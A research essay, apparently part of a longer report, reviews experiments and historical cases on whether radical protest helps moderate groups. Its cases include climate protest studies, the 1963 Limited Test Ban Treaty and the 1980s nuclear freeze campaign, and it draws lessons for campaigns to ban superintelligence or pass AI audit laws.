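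Dasch and colleagues reported that the peaceful group did gain in this study, by about half a point, among participants who were sympathetic to environmental causes, but not among unsympathetic ones. This is plausible, because people who oppose the cause are unlikely to join a protest whatever its tactics. But the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). The British study could not settle whether the two respond differently, because only 6.8 per cent of its participants scored at or below the midpoint on sympathy.

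The two studies also cast doubt on Simpson and colleagues' explanation of contrast, which is that people support moderates because they look less extreme beside radicals. British participants rated PlanetVeg slightly *more* extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 out of 7) than when it was not (2.08), yet they identified with PlanetVeg more and supported it more. American participants rated Green Uintah about equally extreme either way. Perhaps some people simply side with the peaceful group when an article describes a peaceful and a violent one.

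*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a self-published study, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found a difference in support of only 0.03 standard deviations. Kane chose the sample size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original effect of 0.50. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.38, so the result counts against a gain as large as the British one but is compatible with a gain of 0.14. Kane's sample was also less female and less conservative than the British one, and the story about a university canteen may have meant less to Americans.

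The largest experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a more moderate climate group. The 8,001 participants, chosen to represent the French population, read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. If the five conditions were about equal in size, the experiment should have been able to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Whether a radical group makes a moderate one look better by contrast may depend on the country, the comparison group, or how sharply the text separates the two organisations.

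### When moderates distance themselves

*They're going too far*, a preprint, describes a preregistered experiment on how moderates' responses to radicals affect their own support. The sample of 1,407 Austrian adults included only non-activists and matched the population by age, gender and region. A radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group, but only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. When the moderates endorsed those actions, they gained no support.

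The researchers' analysis suggests that, as in the American experiments, participants saw moderates who distanced themselves from the radicals as less radical, identified with them more and therefore supported them more. This fits Gupta's view that a positive flank effect depends on outsiders being able to tell the groups apart. But the moderates in the experiments of Simpson and colleagues gained support without saying anything about the radicals, so distancing may not be necessary when the difference is already obvious, though keeping silent is different from endorsing vandalism.

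The Austrian moderates distanced themselves from actions, but organisations that want a warhead ceiling or an audit law would usually have to distance themselves from a demand, because most people asking for a ban have broken no laws. It is much less clear that this would help. Condemning vandalism shows that a group respects other people's property, whereas condemning a demand for a ban could look like a quarrel over strategy between people with the same worries. It could also anger supporters who want the ban, and an experiment on the general public is unlikely to detect that.

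### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Experiments with invented groups can show only how people react when they first hear of them. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, studied a real campaign. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that uses disruptive protest, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022, with activists climbing the gantries over the road. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people just before the blockade and surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards.

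Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, reported that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate organisation. A one-point rise in awareness was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points in identification with it (p = 0.004). The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, an increase the researchers equated with 1.75 million people.

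The campaign can't account for all of that increase. Average awareness rose from 2.71 to 2.92, and multiplying that 0.21-point rise by 0.09 gives an expected rise in support of about 0.02 points, a third of the actual rise from 4.35 to 4.41. The rest must have come from something else or from chance. An obvious candidate is the COP27 climate conference, which ran from 6 to 18 November and overlapped with both the blockade and the second survey.

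COP27 might even explain the link with awareness, if people who followed climate news more closely that fortnight heard more about both organisations. Social Change Lab replied that awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, whereas general interest in the climate should have produced both links. This is a fair argument, though it relies on a null result.

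Self-reported awareness is a weak measure. After the blockade, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87 per cent, but around 60 per cent also said they had heard of an organisation the researchers had invented. A reader of the researchers' summary suggested that the survey might be detecting people who like to appear informed about the environment and who also say they support Friends of the Earth. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes a constant habit of exaggeration, but not the effect of the first survey, which may have made people notice Just Stop Oil in the news. The questionnaire also described the two organisations one after the other, and the researchers accept that this may have sharpened the contrast.

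Support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 between the surveys, which the researchers attribute mostly to COP27. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated, if anything, with slightly lower support, but the association wasn't significant (p = 0.19). There were signs of polarisation, with greater awareness linked to more support among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and less support among those who did not. This pattern was strong when the researchers compared different people (p < 0.001) but not when they tracked changes in the same people (p = 0.14). Tracking the same people gives better evidence of what the campaign caused, because people who know a lot about climate groups differ from others in many ways.

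People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth either. Social Change Lab had found an increase in willingness to act after the group's April 2022 campaign against oil depots, and suggests that the public may see blocking a motorway as less legitimate than targeting depots. Here too, the moderate organisation gained some goodwill, but no increase in support for its policies can be traced to the radicals.

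### Does disruption reduce support for the cause?

Some research finds that disruptive protest reduces public support for the cause, which would hurt a moderate measure even if the moderates' reputation improved. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported six experiments on protest by movements including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways, vandalised property or did other things that seemed harmful or highly disruptive. In five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their previous views.

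Two of those three researchers also worked on the 2022 flank experiments. The earlier experiments measured how extreme protest affects support for the movement that carries it out, and the later ones measured how it affects support for a separate moderate group. The findings are compatible because the public can turn against the radicals and towards the moderates at the same time.

Findings on support for the cause itself do conflict. In the French experiment, extreme protest reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme protest reduced it further. But researchers writing in The Conversation's *Just Stop Oil* reported that disliking protesters does not lower people's support for the protesters' demands. They had repeated the finding with British, American and Polish participants and with nonviolent protests over racial justice, abortion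 and climate change, but had not yet published that work.

These disagreements don't extend to the radical group's own standing, which nearly always suffers. Participants in two studies covered by Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) judged activists who blockaded and spray-painted property to be more immoral than activists who held placards at a rally. They also identified less with the radical activists and supported them less.

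Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence that radical tactics can backfire concerns violence. Dasch and colleagues cite Wasow's finding that violent protest in 1960s America drew attention away from civil rights and led more white voters to vote Republican. They also cite evidence that the Green Party lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. But a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests estimated that conservatives supported the movement's main policy goals more strongly when nearby protests mixed peaceful and violent action.

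Armed groups don't have a consistent effect either. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined 106 mass nonviolent campaigns and found that an armed flank had no general effect on whether they succeeded. Dasch and colleagues list *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, published the same year, among the studies finding favourable effects. However, uprisings with armed radicals are a poor guide to petitions and treaty conferences.

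### A review and a later study

*Rebels With a Cause* (Chamberlain and Madsen, 2025) systematically reviews research on how the public responds to radical protest. According to a summary in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from a University of Hamburg research group, radical groups usually either strengthen or weaken the moderates. Many of the studies find positive effects, but violence makes a negative effect more likely. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as people understand the radicals' concerns and don't think their actions cross a moral line.

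Experiments that find no effect on moderates may be less exceptional than they seem, because journals may be more willing to publish an experiment that finds an effect. Two of the null results described above come from a preprint and a self-published replication, which a review of the published literature could easily miss. But the Austrian experiment, which did find an effect, is also a preprint, so publication bias is only a possibility.

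In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (July 2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues studied how long the effects last. They analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. The moderates were Fridays for Future, which mostly organised authorised demonstrations, and the radicals were the Last Generation, which blocked roads and committed acts of vandalism. The language model GPT-4-Turbo rated how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against those of human readers.

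Opinion of Fridays for Future might have changed after the Last Generation appeared for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened after coverage of each group. In the news articles, the odds of a more favourable text were 20 per cent higher for every ten articles about the Last Generation in the previous 30 days than for every ten about Fridays for Future. This counts as a positive flank effect, but it arose because repeated coverage of Fridays for Future made articles less favourable, while coverage of the Last Generation left them about the same.

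Coverage of the Last Generation, the more radical group, had a positive flank effect on commenters at left-leaning outlets and a negative one on commenters at right-leaning outlets. At left-leaning outlets, the odds of a favourable view of the more moderate Fridays for Future rose by 7 per cent for every ten recent articles about the Last Generation and fell by 10 per cent for every ten about Fridays for Future. At right-leaning outlets, the odds fell by 5 per cent after coverage of the Last Generation and rose by 4 per cent after coverage of Fridays for Future.

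Most of these effects disappeared over longer periods. The exception was a negative effect among commenters at left-leaning outlets, where every 100 articles about Fridays for Future increased the odds of a favourable comment by 14 per cent, compared with only 7 per cent for every 100 about the Last Generation. Commenters are far from typical readers, and other events could have caused these changes. Still, the findings suggest that the contrast people show minutes after reading about a radical group may fade. A legislature can take years to pass a law, so a short-lived improvement in the moderates' image would help only if it coincided with a vote.

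The tone of coverage could matter as much as the amount. Climate Matters also describes a study of German news by Meyer and colleagues, which found that reports on the Last Generation focused on extremism and crime, while reports on Fridays for Future more often covered the movement's demands. A lawful ban campaign would probably get more coverage of its demands than the Last Generation did, but may get less coverage overall.

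### The experiment a ban campaign needs

All the flank experiments above concern animals, food or the environment, and only Simpson and colleagues varied demands separately from tactics. Their experiment needs repeating with a demand for a total ban on a technology, and with support for a specific smaller measure as the outcome instead of support for an organisation.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a lawful group that wants to ban superintelligence, a group that wants only reporting duties, or neither, and then ask everyone whether they would support compulsory audits. They could also vary whether the group that wants a ban welcomes the audits or denounces them as useless. Based on the arithmetic of blocked compromises, the group's response to audits may matter more than its demand for a ban. Researchers would need about 800 people in each condition to have an 80 per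 cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations between two conditions.

People can say they support a policy without giving anything up, so a better version would give participants something to lose. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, used such a method to study climate activism and media coverage, with 555 people in one experiment and 1,907 in another. The experiments combined news-style stories with a real-effort task and a decision about donating real money to a climate-related cause. A study of support for an audit law might let participants decide whether to sign a real petition to their representative.

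## Did the ban-the-bomb movement help bring about the 1963 test ban?

Six years of protest probably helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963. Some protest groups asked for an end to testing, while more radical ones wanted to get rid of the weapons, and there is much less evidence that the radical groups helped. The treaty was the first formal nuclear arms control agreement. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allows them underground.

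### The groups and their demands

The largest American group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Its chairmen were Norman Cousins, editor of *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. SANE's first newspaper advertisement, in November 1957, called on all countries to stop testing at once. By mid-1958 it had 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to *A Long March* (Weigel 1987). Radical pacifists who found SANE too moderate formed the Committee for Non-Violent Action (CNVA). Its members sailed into the Pacific test zones, climbed the fence of a missile base in Nebraska and boarded missile submarines in Connecticut.

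Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in February 1958, demanding that the country renounce nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. In October 1960 its president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, resigned to lead the Committee of 100, which used mass civil disobedience for the same cause. CND is the nearest parallel to a lawful campaign for a total ban, though it could only ask its own government to disarm.

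The moderate and radical groups were not easy to tell apart. The Spectator (1963) traced CND to a meeting called by the National Council for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons Tests, so in Britain a campaign for the limited measure led to the campaign for the larger one. Russell and CND's chairman, Canon John Collins, were also honorary sponsors of SANE.

### Did officials offer a test ban to calm the alarm?

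Protest clearly worried the American government. In the late 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from testing would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023). The three nuclear powers stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated. But the Soviet Union had also put Washington in a difficult political position, the National Security Archive notes, by announcing at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its own tests.

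One document shows officials worrying specifically about radical demands. In December 1959 the State Department and the United States Information Agency analysed *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout from a nuclear war kills the last survivors in Australia. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, quotes their warning that the film's appeal for banning nuclear weapons could lead audiences to think of "radical solutions" rather than "practical safeguarded disarmament measures". Officials would need to make this distinction before conceding something to the moderates. But in the passages Boyer quotes, they criticise the film and don't suggest any concession.

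The British government fought the moderates and the radicals together, as the historian Lawrence Wittner showed from government files in *The Misuse of the High-minded* (1991). On 24 March 1958, five weeks after CND's launch, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked a minister, Charles Hill, to organise a campaign against it. Macmillan wanted to know how to "exploit the differences between those who oppose our policy". He could have done so by agreeing to a test ban, which would have isolated the unilateral disarmers. Hill instead looked for sympathetic churchmen, scientists and intellectuals, and had it suggested to broadcasters that they invite them to speak. That May, when 618 British scientists signed a petition for an international agreement to end testing, Hill briefed journalists against the petition and reported with satisfaction that the Sunday papers had ignored it.

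Russell had drafted that petition, which may have made it easier for Hill to treat the test ban as part of CND's campaign. If so, the radicals hurt the smaller measure, at least for a while. But Macmillan joined the testing moratorium a few months later. Wittner's files run only to 1959, so they don't cover what ministers were thinking when they negotiated the treaty.

The best witness to Kennedy's thinking is his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner recalled that women marched around the White House every morning and that Kennedy would tell him, "Your ladies are out there again." The women were from Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961 to oppose atmospheric testing. Wiesner said this group, SANE and others made Kennedy aware of the health hazard of testing every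 day. He later credited the movement with persuading Kennedy to support the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*.

This is good evidence that protest mattered, but not that there was a positive flank effect. Women Strike for Peace and SANE used lawful means to call for an end to tests, and Kennedy gave them part of what they asked for. Wiesner did not say that Kennedy feared the CNVA or wanted to head off a demand for disarmament. Kennedy had little reason to do either, because there was no realistic prospect of the United States giving up its nuclear weapons.

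Some people inside the movement doubted that protest had influenced Kennedy at all. The sociologist Nathan Glazer, who belonged to a small peace group, argued in *The Peace Movement in America, 1961* that the new administration took disarmament seriously because its scientific advisers did. He noted that only one senator, Hubert Humphrey, had spoken up for disarmament, and only occasionally. Glazer admitted he would have liked to believe the opposite, which makes his judgement more credible. But he was writing more than two years before the treaty, and before Women Strike for Peace existed.

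### Norman Cousins as go-between

The movement's most direct contribution was diplomatic. Cousins was due to visit the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on behalf of Pope John XXIII, and in November 1962 he asked Kennedy whether he should carry a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the United States wanted peaceful relations and a test ban. Khrushchev was receptive, but the negotiations stalled early in 1963 over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April. After a six-hour conversation, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's.

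Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter drew on. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June 1963, announcing new talks in Moscow and a halt to American atmospheric tests. The negotiators finished the treaty six weeks later. Cousins also organised a citizens' committee to campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

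Wittner, in *Looking Back*, considers Cousins's role critical. He quotes Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, also thinks historians have overlooked Cousins, but describes his part as small. Either way, Cousins was useful because both leaders would talk to him. He was a well-known editor who wanted a measure that both governments were already discussing. Kennedy probably would not have given the same errand to someone who had boarded a missile submarine.

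### Senator Dodd and the purge of SANE

SANE's moderation did not protect it from attack. On 13 May 1960, six days before SANE's large rally at Madison Square Garden in New York, a Senate subcommittee questioned Henry Abrams, one of the rally's organisers, about Communist infiltration. Senator Thomas Dodd, who led the inquiry, insisted that he wasn't investigating anyone's opinion of nuclear testing. In a letter that October, *The Case of Dr. Pauling* (1960), he called opposition to testing mistaken but widely held, and "in some measure, the position of the administration".

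SANE told Dodd it resented his interference, but its leaders then set out to remove Communists and their sympathisers. Local groups in New York had to apply for new charters, which barred anyone whose party or political allegiance prevented them from judging totalitarian countries by the same standards as others. Glazer estimated that about 25 of the roughly 50 New York groups had refused or would refuse to apply. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had organised a worldwide petition against testing, resigned as a sponsor. A. J. Muste, a leading figure in the CNVA, criticised SANE in print, and many students thought it had given in to a witch-hunt.

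The purge didn't satisfy SANE's opponents either. In March 1961 the subcommittee's chairman, Senator James Eastland, repeated the charge, even though SANE had ended the New York charters four months earlier. SANE's programme also matched official American policy, according to supporters cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. In December 1962 a House committee held similar hearings on Women Strike for Peace.

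This was assimilation, but the bad reputation came from Communists, not from pacifists who climbed fences. The demand for a total ban may have contributed indirectly. In 1950 a Communist-led committee issued the Stockholm Peace Appeal, which called for the "unconditional prohibition of the atomic weapon". Glazer wrote that until 1957 many Americans saw the whole peace movement as a tool of Soviet policy. But Moscow also wanted a test ban, so supporting one could arouse the same suspicion, and SANE might have been investigated even if nobody had called for abolition.

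Glazer thought the purge cost SANE its left wing but made it more attractive to politically experienced people who had refused to work with Communists. The purge may also have made it easier for Kennedy to use Cousins as an emissary two years later, though no document shows that Kennedy took it into account. The split weakened SANE but did not noticeably delay the treaty.

### The split in Britain

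CND's leaders worried that radical tactics would cost them votes. In September 1960 Russell planned to tell a rally in Trafalgar Square that he supported people who broke the law in protest. His colleagues dissuaded him because the Labour Party, then in opposition, was about to vote on unilateral disarmament at its conference. The Committee of 100 went public soon afterwards, and Russell stepped down as CND's president on 24 October.

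The new committee was popular at first and raised more money in its first year than CND had in its own. But by the end of 1961, according to CND's history of the period, one of the committee's leading members was complaining that it had become "a rowdy show" for the press. Collins also thought some of the publicity did harm, and CND announced that people mainly interested in disruption were not welcome. Russell resigned from the committee in January 1963, which a Home Office file quoted by The Independent called "the biggest blow to their prestige".

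The dates don't fit the idea that Macmillan accepted a test ban to calm the radicals. If he had, we would expect him to have been most eager for one in 1961, when the Committee of 100 was strongest, and less interested as it collapsed. Britain signed the treaty seven months after Russell's resignation. The Home Secretary still took the threat of disorder seriously in mid-1963, but he recommended a committee of police, prosecutors and defence officials to co-ordinate the response to demonstrations.

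### Fallout, Cuba and inspections

Several other causes could have produced a treaty without radicals. The tests themselves frightened people. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and made Japanese fishermen ill, killing one, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in American wheat and milk. Late that year 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue. Boyer credits the test-ban campaign with intensifying public opposition to testing, but notes that this opposition weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

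The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of August 1961, and the United States soon followed. Wiesner had advised against it. He believed the decision was more political than technical, because the military, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the newspapers were all pressing Kennedy to test. Despite a large protest movement, the domestic pressure that mattered that year was for testing.

Both governments became more interested in a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to Wiesner, they had come so close to nuclear war that the risks of a test ban seemed trivial. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, and stresses Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race and raise Soviet living standards.

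The treaty left out underground tests because a ban on them was hard to verify, as they were much harder to detect from abroad than explosions in the air. In Wiesner's account, the Soviet Union would accept two to four inspections and the United States wanted six to eight. He thought five would have been a sensible compromise and that the exact number was militarily unimportant, since most officials never expected to carry out an inspection. The inspections were mainly meant to stop American opponents of the treaty from claiming that the Russians were cheating. Senators had warned Kennedy that they might reject the treaty, so he didn't compromise. Wiesner said a partial ban met milder opposition because it let the laboratories keep developing weapons.

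### Did the treaty cost the movement its larger aim?

SANE had described a test ban as "a place to begin" on arms control, but much of the movement disappeared after the 1963 treaty. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent by 1965.

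The weapons programmes continued after the treaty. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after it than in the five years before. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the moratorium covered almost three of the five earlier years, but testing didn't slow down. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later said the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

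This looks like co-optation, though not necessarily in bad faith. Wiesner remembered Kennedy as sad that the treaty had done nothing to stop the arms race. SANE was especially vulnerable to it because much of its early publicity was about contaminated food and genetic damage. Once the explosions moved underground, people who had joined to protect their children's milk had largely got what they wanted.

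But the earlier moratorium had removed the same danger without ending the protests. Glazer noticed that fallout lost its urgency after testing stopped in 1958, yet SANE filled Madison Square Garden 19 months later, because long-range missiles had given people something new to fear. After 1963, relations between the superpowers improved, and the Vietnam War took many activists' attention. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists both among the causes of the movement's decline, along with exhaustion and the reassurance the treaty provided. The treaty alone probably wouldn't have caused the decline.

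The movement lost something by accepting the partial treaty only if it could have won more. No nuclear government was offering disarmament in 1963, so the treaty can't have displaced it. A ban on all testing was more achievable. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy found so much enthusiasm for the treaty when he toured the country afterward that he came back thinking he would have fought harder for a comprehensive ban if he had known. But public enthusiasm for a finished agreement didn't mean that 67 senators would have voted for one that required inspections, and Khrushchev said that he hadn't dared to ask his own colleagues for more. Most countries did not agree to a treaty ending all nuclear tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

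## What did the 1980s campaigns for a nuclear freeze and disarmament win?

After the protests of the early 1960s faded, the United States had no comparable movement against nuclear weapons until 1980. The new campaign asked both superpowers to stop building them, and neither did. But the campaign changed how President Ronald Reagan talked about nuclear war, and it probably got arms talks started sooner than his administration wanted. In Western Europe, protesters tried to keep out a new generation of American missiles. The first arrived in late 1983, and a treaty signed in December 1987 abolished them along with their Soviet counterparts. Historians still disagree about whether the protesters, Reagan or the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev deserve most of the credit for the treaty.

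### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the American campaign's founding document, began her career as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There she learned about the dispute over inspections that had blocked a full test ban in 1963. According to Bradford Martin's *Calling to Halt* (2011), she wondered why the two sides hadn't compromised on five inspections a year.

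In 1979 several American peace groups were campaigning for a unilateral moratorium on making nuclear weapons. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree". In April 1980 she published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She later explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

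The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, written around 1984, describes the proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union would stop making plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons, stop testing and assembling warheads, and stop testing, producing and deploying missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons. Each could repair its existing weapons and replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type. Reductions would follow later.

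The freeze was moderate compared with abolition because it would have left the superpowers with all of their roughly 50,000 warheads. It was also milder than unilateral disarmament because neither side would have had to stop alone. Forsberg wanted a "very middle class" movement.

The freeze was radical compared with established arms control. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped some weapons but let both sides modernise within those limits. A freeze would have ended the main American nuclear programmes of the time, including the MX missile, the B-1 bomber, and the cruise and Pershing II missiles meant for Europe. On numbers, however, it asked for less than SALT II. That 1979 treaty, which the Senate never ratified, would have required the Soviet Union to cut its forces.

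Supporters of SALT split over the freeze. Some endorsed it, while others thought it would take years to negotiate and distract from ratifying SALT II. A third group doubted that it would work as policy but backed it to press Reagan to negotiate, deliberately using it as a radical flank.

### The freeze in Congress

Support for a freeze spread quickly. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns passed freeze resolutions, and on 12 June about 750,000 people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest protest rally in American history until then. An April poll found 74 per cent of Americans in favour of a freeze. But Martin cites another poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze and about as many opposed one if it would lock in a Soviet advantage.

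On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution weaker than Forsberg's text. She wanted an immediate freeze, but they wanted the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead and backed a rival resolution that would delay a freeze until both sides had reduced to equal levels. Activists called it the "phony freeze". On 5 August the House of Representatives rejected the campaign's version by 204 votes to 202 and passed the one Reagan backed.

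That autumn, voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that held referendums, with about 60 per cent in favour overall. Democrats also gained seats in the House, and freeze supporters claimed that their movement had won the party 20 to 30 seats. The claim is hard to check because unemployment, which had reached its highest level since the Depression, could also explain the gains.

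The new House passed a non-binding freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. By then its opponents had added many amendments, and the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Both sides claimed victory. The Senate rejected Kennedy's version on 31 October by 58 votes to 40.

Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, uses White House files to argue that politicians borrowed the movement's popularity to win elections and then diluted its demand. The record supports him on the dilution, but it is less clear that the dilution prevented a law. Even the original non-binding resolution had failed in the House, and the Senate had a Republican majority. The campaign did lose a simple message and a reliable way of telling allies from opponents.

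### The MX missile and the build-down

The campaign did better against one weapon, the MX, a planned intercontinental missile with ten warheads that could each hit a different target. On 21 July 1982 the House approved money to produce it. In *Statement on House of Representatives Approval of Funds for Production*, Reagan (1982) praised the vote as "strong, bipartisan action". On 7 December the House voted 245 to 176 to remove all $988 million in production funds. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, the journalists Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history.

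Two things had changed in between. One was the election, and The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* reported that Congress strongly felt the election's message. The other was Dense Pack, a widely ridiculed plan to put the missiles close together in one field of silos. Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat who usually voted for weapons, opposed the money because he thought Dense Pack would be useless by the time it was ready.

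Votes on other weapons suggest that the MX's own weaknesses mattered a great deal. According to Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*, the House shouted down an attempt to cut $3.9 billion for the B-1 bomber the next day. In July it had refused by 311 to 74 to cut the Pershing II, a vote listed in Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 544* (1982). A freeze would have stopped both weapons, so if public support for it had been enough by itself to defeat a weapon, both should have been in danger too.

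Reagan then appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, which recommended pairing the MX with a small mobile missile. Several senators who disliked both the freeze and Reagan's negotiating position took the opportunity to propose a "build-down", under which each country would retire two warheads for every new one it deployed. To deploy one MX with ten warheads, the United States would have to retire 20 older warheads. Unlike a freeze, this allowed new weapons as long as the total fell.

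The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a letter in which the senators asked Reagan to adopt the build-down and the commission's advice on arms control. In return he could expect help with modernising the missile force. Late in May 1983, three weeks after the House passed its freeze resolution, both houses approved money for the MX. That autumn the administration added a version of the build-down to its position in the strategic arms talks.

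The freeze served as the radical flank in this bargain. After the Senate rejected it on 31 October, the build-down's sponsors offered their own amendment so that senators who had voted against the freeze could vote for some kind of arms control. The Senate voted 84 to 13 to keep the amendment alive, on condition that the sponsors then withdrew it. The freeze had made a middle position attractive, but the senators had bargaining power because Reagan needed their votes for the MX.

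The build-down's supporters gained little. Soviet negotiators left the strategic talks in December 1983 without agreeing to return, and no treaty included the build-down. According to a press cutting in the Reagan Library (2024), Senator William Cohen, who helped write the proposal, had told a hearing that he would stop voting for the MX so that the build-down would not look like "a meaningless link in the process of procuring the MX missile".

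The freeze resolution may even have helped the MX missile. Members of Congress could vote for a popular, non-binding freeze and then for the missile, and some did. In December 1983 the campaign tried to prevent this by asking Congress to stop funding the testing and deployment of new missiles if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and deploying them. Members could no longer support both, and the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell.

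The House voted 219 to 213 to fund the MX missile in March 1985, a result that the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213* attributed to Reagan's personal lobbying. Soon afterwards Congress capped the programme at 50 missiles, a quarter of the 200 originally planned. Zwart (2012) attributes the reduction to opposition in Congress, rivalry between the armed services, competition for money and changes in strategy. The dispute was older than the freeze campaign, as Congress had by then voted on the missile about 30 times in 11 years. The campaign probably deserves part of the credit for the cap, but the other nuclear programmes continued largely as planned.

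### What the White House said and did

Reagan's aides worried about the freeze from early 1982. In an April memo quoted by Maar, national security adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Robert McFarlane, ran an interdepartmental group that sent officials around the country to argue against it. McFarlane later recalled that they feared for the weapons budget and the 1984 election.

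James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, argued that unless the administration adopted the "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Reagan had said in October 1981 that a limited nuclear war was possible, but on 17 April 1982 he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

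This change in language is the campaign's best-documented effect, because the aides wrote down what they were trying to do. Some of Reagan's allies thought the change had gone too far. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative fundraising group, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

The movement also seems to have affected when talks began. Wittner argues this in Boston Review from interviews with Reagan's officials, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in a 1998 book that protest had pushed American governments towards arms negotiations. Reagan announced strategic arms talks in the autumn of 1981 but did not open them then. Early in 1982, Steven Miller warned in *Nuclear Arms Control* that the freeze debate could drag the administration into talks before it was ready. Reagan presented his proposal in a speech on 9 May, and the talks opened in June. Santese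 (2023), in *The SDI*, finds from White House papers that the speech was partly meant to regain control of the public debate, and that Reagan gave it before finishing the military build-up he thought he needed first.

Talks are a smaller gain than a treaty, and Reagan's opening offer asked for deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. Most observers thought he wanted a stalemate. The offer became more flexible after Congress made arms control a condition of paying for the MX. McFarlane recalled that getting the money required an arms control policy "worthy of the name". Concern about MX funding therefore seems to have moved the administration more than the marches alone did.

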